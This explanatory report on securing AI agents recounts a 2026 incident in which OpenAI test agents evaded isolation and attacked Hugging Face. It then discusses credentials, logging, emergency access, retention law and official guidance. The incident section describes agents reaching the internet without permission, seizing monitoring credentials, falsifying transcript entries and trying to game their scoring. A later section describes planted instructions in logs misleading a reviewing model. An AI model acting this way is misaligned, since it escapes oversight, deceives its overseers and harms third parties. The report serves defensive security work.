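OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software store, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

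The timeline comes mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The time of the last recovered action comes from Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
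| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had administrator access to the software store. They revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
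| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |

OpenAI's monitoring detected trouble two weeks before the intrusion, but the company made the wrong decision about how to respond. On 27 June, responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were passing messages. OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

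The response on 19 July was faster but still slow compared with how quickly agents act. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown. In that time, agents took over more of OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 remained until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the tests. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

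Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security signals, and says the combination of signals exposed the attack. noze adds that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the signals' priority or combined them in time. About 58 hours, mostly over a weekend, passed between the intruders first obtaining internal data and their last recovered action.

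The attack lasted long enough for review to make a difference. noze reports that the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds on average. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most actions in the attack failed. An alert that stopped the agents within an hour of the first disclosure would have come before they first ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems, at 16:07.

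### What the records could establish

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. It retrieved much of the evidence from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base, then matched those logs with records from its own systems. The match matters because the agents could have altered the logs on the outside machine.

These records let Hugging Face establish that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and had not altered any public models or datasets. noze reports that network records also ruled out bulk copying from one internal database. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that every destructive call to the cloud provider included an argument that made it only a simulation. If the log had kept only the names of the calls, they would have looked like real attempts at destruction.

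At first, neither company's records identified the other's part in the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored externally and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. The address of OpenAI's software store and an external storage account also appeared in both investigations. These shared details linked the two investigations as a correlation identifier would, but only after the attack had ended.

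Hugging Face says language models let it do in hours analysis that would usually take days. But commercial models refused much of the work because the logs contained attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. An organisation that plans to review logs with a model should test the model on logs containing attack commands before an incident.

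The METR and Redwood investigators had other records: 1.2 million entries from the main message board and the written reasoning and actions of about 1,300 agents. They sampled 100 random messages and looked for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Some of the missing records were lost when the agents' environments reset.

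The agents' transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some transcripts also contained false entries. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 in which the record of a tool call did not match what the agent had run. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to falsify entries affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account that the false entries were in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

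The agents' motive remains uncertain too. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar account. The investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. This view is better supported because many agents already believed their tasks had no solution. But the investigators relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and acknowledge that it could have misled them.

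Both companies have corrected their accounts. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that Hugging Face replaced a stronger claim about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. He argues that a dated correction preserves what each organisation knew at the time, and so is not a failure of reporting.

Other cases in 2026 took longer to surface. An agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. The access came to light in August, and the government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the event. On 30 July, Anthropic published a disclosure about evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier. These dates alone do not show how much of the delay came from detection and how much from investigation or the decision to report.

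### What the companies changed

Hugging Face says it replaced the affected credentials, tightened controls on its internal clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The alert change addresses the delay between detection and decision, which mattered during the weekend attack.

OpenAI's report describes broader changes. Many agents had shared a credential for the software store. The company stopped giving that credential to new research tasks in early July, before the intrusion, and later removed the store from the environment where those tasks run. It is still restricting network access, adding sensors to its machines and building a tool to stop all tests of a given kind at once.

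OpenAI is also extending a system that monitors models' written reasoning and actions, to cover every task in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At the pace of 11 July, agents could take about 320 actions during those two 30-minute periods. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

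OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that a reviewer model used in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Both claims come from looking back at a known incident, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either system, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the alerts would be correct. An earlier alert might not have prevented the attack, since the alert on 27 June did not.

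The new rule for serious alerts should help most with that problem, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. However, each false alarm that staff cannot clear in 30 minutes will interrupt legitimate work. If this happens often, staff may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

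## Running costs, outages and the log's own risks

Outages in these controls, like false alarms, can interrupt legitimate work. An agent with short-lived tokens soon stops if the authorization server fails, because it can't renew them. A company that requires a record of every action has to decide whether agents may keep working when the log is unavailable. The log also gathers passwords, prompts and personal data in one place, where an attacker can steal them.

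### The load on the authorization server

If every agent always has a current token for each service it uses, the number of tokens the server issues each second is

agents × services per agent / token lifetime in seconds

For 30,000 agents that each use five services, this gives:

| Lifetime | Tokens a second | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.7 | 150,000 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 3.6 million |
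| 15 minutes | 167 | 14.4 million |
| 1 minute | 2,500 | 216 million |

Cutting token lifetimes from 15 minutes to one minute multiplies the server's load by 15 and shortens the time a thief can use a stolen token by at most 14 minutes. If the server logs one kilobyte per token, its daily log volume rises from about 14 to 216 gigabytes.

The actual load depends on when agents request tokens. If agents replace each 15-minute token after 12 minutes, to be safe, the rate rises from 167 to 208 requests a second. If they instead request a token only when they are about to use a service, and each uses one service at a time, the rate falls to 33.

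Requests also arrive in surges. Suppose the server can issue 500 tokens a second, three times the average load, and all 30,000 agents start work at 09:00. They need 150,000 tokens, so the last agent waits five minutes. Those tokens expire between 09:15 and 09:20, so the server runs at full capacity for another five minutes. Agents that retry immediately when they get no answer make the queue longer. The usual remedy is for each agent to renew at a random point in the second half of the token's life and to wait longer after each failed attempt.

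An outage causes the same surge. If the server is down for more than 15 minutes, every token will have expired by the time it returns, and all the agents will request new ones at once.

Automatic renewal prevents outages caused by an administrator forgetting to renew a certificate, but it makes the agents depend on a server that has to be working every few minutes. Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, but credentials can still expire if that server fails.

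Differences between clocks set a practical lower limit on token lifetimes. A database whose clock is 30 seconds fast rejects tokens 30 seconds early, which shortens the life of a 15-minute token by 3% and that of a one-minute token by half. If the clock is slow, the database may reject a new token because its time of issue appears to be in the future. Services can allow for such differences, but an allowance of 30 seconds lets a one-minute token work for 90 seconds.

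### Tasks that outlast their credentials

Suppose the repair agent reruns the nightly job, which takes 70 minutes, under a grant that lasts an hour. When the grant expires at 10:00, the authorization server rejects the token renewal, and the job stops with only some of the day's orders copied.

The database could check the token only when the job starts and let it finish, but then a job that the engineer wanted to stop would finish too. The agent could ask for a longer grant before it begins, if it can estimate accurately how long the job will take. A job that copies many rows is safer if the agent works in batches and saves its position after each one, so that it can continue under a new grant without copying anything twice. A change to the table's structure is better done as a single transaction, which the database undoes completely if the agent loses its permission before the end.

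Whoever writes the grant should also plan for cleanup. If the permission to restore the old table expires at the same time as the permission to change it, the agent can't repair its half-finished work, and the engineer has to do it.

### Three parts that all have to work

Suppose the reporting database is available 99.9% of the time, and so are the authorization server and the log. If every action needs all three and they fail independently, the availability is

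0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

| Parts that must work | Availability | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Database and authorization server | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
| Database, authorization server and log | 99.7% | 26.3 hours |

Adding the two controls triples the downtime, even though each is as reliable as the database. A second copy of each control would remove nearly all the extra downtime. Two authorization servers that fail independently and are each down 0.1% of the time are both down for about 32 seconds a year. In practice, the gain is smaller because one faulty configuration can stop both copies.

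The main official guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends checking every request at a central decision point and also avoiding single points of failure. An organisation can do both only if the decision point has several copies that don't share the same weaknesses.

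Signed tokens reduce the dependence on the authorization server because the database can check them itself. If agents renew five minutes before expiry, an outage of up to five minutes does not stop any agent that already has its tokens. Longer-lived tokens can keep agents working through longer outages, but a revoked token may also keep working longer. A service that checks every call with the authorization server stops accepting revoked tokens quickly, but an outage affects it immediately.

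A local queue does the same for the log. The database writes each record to its own disk and forwards it when the central log is back online. At 200 one-kilobyte records a second, a ten-gigabyte queue fills in about 14 hours. However, an intruder who controls the machine can delete records before they are forwarded.

### Stopping or continuing when a control is down

A system fails closed if it stops work when a control is unavailable, and fails open if it lets work continue. The choice should depend on what the action can damage, and somebody has to make it before the outage. One reasonable division for the repair agent's company would be:

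| Action | Authorization server down | Central log down |
|---|---|---|
| Searching public documentation | Continue | Continue |
| Reading the job's logs | Continue until the token expires | Continue, with records in a local queue |
| Changing the reporting table | Continue until the token expires, then stop | Continue only if the database keeps its own lasting record |
| Deleting data, paying money or changing permissions | Stop | Stop |
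| Restoring a service that people urgently need | A person uses emergency access | A person continues and keeps a separate record |

Failing open gives an attacker a reason to disable the control first. If an agent makes two calls a second and keeps working when the log is down, a log with 99.9% availability will miss about 63,000 of the agent's calls a year. An attacker who can cause the outage can choose which calls go unrecorded. Failing closed instead lets anyone who can overload the authorization server stop all of the company's agents.

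The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents by default stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, while keeping partial functions running where possible. This is usually right, since most agent tasks can wait an hour. Companies keep an emergency route for systems that can't always wait, such as a hospital's medication records or a payment system in the middle of the day.

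### Emergency access

When a production system fails at night and no approver is available, an emergency route gives an engineer powerful access immediately. Engineers call this break-glass access, after the glass on a fire alarm. Badman and Kosinski write that organisations keep it from becoming a permanent back door by strictly limiting how long it lasts, logging it heavily and raising an alert as soon as someone uses it.

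Emergency access can easily turn into standing privilege. It has to work when the authorization server is down, so it usually relies on a credential that the server did not issue and that does not expire after 15 minutes. People also start using it for ordinary work when normal approval is slow. Twenty uses a month at four hours each give somebody administrator rights without approval for 80 hours, or 11% of the month. If nobody changes the credential after each use, everyone who has used it still has access.

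A company can store the credential on a hardware key in a sealed envelope, or split it so that using it requires two people. It should replace the credential after every use, and someone other than the user should review the session on the next working day. The company should also track how often the credential is used. A rise usually means that the normal route is too slow, and shortening the approval queue will help more than another warning about misuse.

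Agents should not have emergency access. An agent that runs into an error and has a way around its limits can decide that the error is an emergency, much as the PocketOS agent decided that deletion was a reasonable step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action.

### What the central parts can do

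Every service trusts the authorization server's signature, so someone who steals its private key can create a token for any agent, with any scope and any expiry time. Short token lifetimes don't protect against this, because the thief can make another token. A broker that holds credentials for hundreds of services is almost as valuable to an attacker.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) address this risk in a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on protecting identity tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. The report covers authorization server architecture and key management, and is meant for federal agencies and cloud providers.

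Keeping the signing key in a hardware module prevents copying, but an intruder on the server may still be able to request signatures. Separate servers for testing and production limit how far one break-in reaches. The services can also enforce their own limits. For example, the reporting database can block all agents from dropping tables, whatever their tokens permit, so that a forged token can't be used to drop them.

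The unified log can reveal forged tokens. A thief who has copied the signing key can create tokens without the authorization server, so the server has no record of issuing them. If the database logs a token identifier that is missing from the server's log, either the server lost a record or someone forged the token, and both possibilities warrant immediate investigation.

Comparing the authorization server's records with the log won't reveal misuse if the same administrator controls both, because that person could create a grant, use it and remove the evidence from each. Under separation of duties, one team runs the server, another runs the log, and neither can change the other's system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend separating the roles of agents that coordinate, agents that read and agents that act, and giving no agent write access to logs. A person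 should review any request to delete log records before it takes effect.

Their guidance includes an invented example of what happens otherwise. A company gives broad write access on its machines to an agent that installs software patches. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

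Separation adds staffing costs and slows urgent work. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time staff before holidays and illness. Two separate teams need at least nine. If two people must approve a request and each answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. A small company can't afford two teams and may do better to send its log to an outside provider that its own administrators can't control, or at least to store checkpoints with one. Separation does not help if the two administrators collude.

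### What the log gives away

A log of an agent's work contains much more than a log of ordinary software. The model's context may include the engineer's messages, customers' order notes, file contents and the results of every call. If a password appears in any of these, the log will contain it too. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post about identity for agents, that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in widely accessible places, including configuration files and logs.

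Diagnostic recordings can leak credentials, as happened at the identity company Okta in 2023. Its support staff used recordings of customers' browser sessions to diagnose login problems. Okta reported that an intruder entered its support system and obtained files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the recordings contained session tokens that still worked, and the intruder used them to take over the sessions of five customers. A complete recording of a login session includes credentials even if nobody meant to collect them.

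Agent logs can also become very large. The agent sends the model its whole context in every round, so a log of complete prompts stores the early text repeatedly. If each of 12 rounds adds 20 kilobytes, the log stores 1.56 megabytes, although only 240 kilobytes are new. At 300,000 such tasks a day, the log grows by 468 gigabytes a day instead of 72. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that this repetitive material makes it harder to find what matters, and they recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash would do this.

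Planted instructions in the log can also mislead a model that reviews it. If a customer's order note contains one, the note stays in the log after the repair agent has finished, and a reviewing model may read it weeks later. The note could contain a claim that security staff have already examined the task. Anthropic keeps tool results away from its automatic reviewer for this reason, but an investigator's model often has to read them to find the cause of an incident. The investigator's model should therefore not be able to close alerts, delete records or call other services. Then, if the planted text misleads the model, the result is a wrong assessment that a person can correct.

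### Redaction and the evidence it removes

Logging a token's hash instead of the token is safer because the log never receives the secret. An investigator can still follow the token's use, because records with the same hash came from the same token.

Hashing protects a token because tokens are long and random. It offers little protection for a telephone number, because a computer that tests a billion numbers a second can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds. For short or predictable data, the software needs a keyed hash such as HMAC, with the key stored separately from the log.

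Automatic filters can search the remaining text for passwords, card numbers and names, but they miss some. If 10,000 secrets a day reach a filter that catches 99% of them, 100 a day still end up in the log, so access limits are also necessary. Most reviewers need to see only the agent, the action, the arguments and the decision. The few who need full prompts can request them for one investigation at a time, which is just-in-time access applied to the log. The system should record what they open.

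Redaction can destroy evidence that investigators need. If a filter removes an order note because it contains a customer's name, it also removes any planted instruction in the note that misled the agent. If it removes every email address, an auditor can no longer tell whether a person approved the actual recipient. Replacing each address with a keyed hash would still let the auditor check whether the approved and actual recipients match.

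Deleting text later causes a different problem, because removing text from a hash chain makes the chain invalid. The software can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. Someone could still guess a short text and check the guess against the hash, so the software adds a random value to the text before hashing it and deletes that value along with the text. An auditor can then establish that a record existed but not what it contained.

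### How long the law requires records

The European Union's AI Act has record-keeping duties for high-risk systems. The repair agent probably falls outside them, but an agent that ranks job applicants would usually be covered. Article 12 requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act divides the duties as follows:

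| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build in automatic event logging | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the automatic logs under its control | The same |

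Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires of them.

The duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Zhao and colleagues report that the start was postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

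The Act describes the purpose of logs but lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about a system. A company could keep its logs for six months and still have no record of who approved an action.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not simply override this limit, because Articles 19 and 26 of the Act make the minimum subject to other laws, particularly data-protection law. A person can ask a company to erase their data, but the GDPR makes an exception for data that the company has a legal duty to process.

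Many companies could reconcile the two by keeping the agent, the grant, the action and its arguments for the full period, replacing names with codes, and deleting full prompts after a few weeks unless they are needed for an investigation. Whether prompts are part of the logs that the Act requires is harder to settle and depends partly on the system's purpose.

Six months of records may also be too little for an investigation. According to IBM, companies take about 246 days to contain a breach that involves stolen credentials. A company that deletes its records after 183 days would by then have lost those from the first two months of the breach, including the entries that show how the thief got in.

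Outside the EU, the rules depend heavily on the sector. Badman and Kosinski cite NIST's catalogue of security controls, which requires US federal agencies and contractors to record the time, type, source and outcome of security events. NIST's more general Cybersecurity Framework also calls for log records but is voluntary. Kasselman and colleagues leave the retention period to each organisation's own policy.

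### Current official guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five co-authors published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It recommends giving agents just-in-time credentials for privileged or high-impact actions and keeping unified audit logs that cover all exchanges between agents. It also recommends that several independent monitoring systems compare what agents report with the system logs.

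An appendix goes further and lists conditions to meet before using agents. One is to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and this condition is not limited to privileged actions. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would exclude much of what companies already do with them. They give no token lifetimes or retention periods, so each organisation has to set its own.

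In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to log agents' actions and outcomes, and to keep a way to interrupt or halt them.

NIST has not yet issued detailed guidance of this kind for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February. Booth and colleagues ask, among other things, whether an agent's identity data should last only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. NIST (2026) also invited comments on auditing and non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. Comments were due by 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

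In mid-November the project was still at an early stage. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" for "super intelligence" and has a summary of the comments. NCCoE is still inviting more comments and has yet to publish a draft project description.

Fisher and Galluzzo's post is the most practical of NIST's publications on agents so far. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. They suggest that organisations start by comparing their existing identity practices with current standards, and they warn against asking people to approve too much. Their advice is largely the same as that of Kasselman and colleagues, since both rely on SPIFFE and OAuth rather than a new system for agents.

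### How far organisations have adopted the controls

Good figures on adoption are scarce. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures on shared API keys, but they do not say in their introduction who ran the survey, how many organisations answered or how those organisations were chosen, so the figures are only a rough guide. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. That ratio covers all kinds of software accounts and does not count agents separately.

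NIST's evidence is less exact, but NIST sells no identity products. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the public comments and on conversations with companies. They report that people commonly give agents their own personal or company credentials, and that just-in-time access is not yet widely used, even where organisations have adopted other modern access controls. They did not conduct a survey, and people who comment on a paper about agent identity probably know more about the subject than most.

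Badman and Kosinski, writing for a vendor, say standing privilege also persists because organisations often give software accounts more permission than they need so that automated processes don't break. A team that has seen a nightly job fail because a token expired has a strong motive to give its agents excess permission too. Making renewal reliable may do more to change the team's mind than another warning about theft.

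Studies of published software don't depend on who answers a survey, but they cover only what developers make public. The analysis of MCP servers that Ganesan cites found that few used OAuth, and Dai and colleagues found no independently checkable records in the agent frameworks they examined. A company may add its own gateway or log, so these studies describe what developers get by default, not how every company runs its agents.
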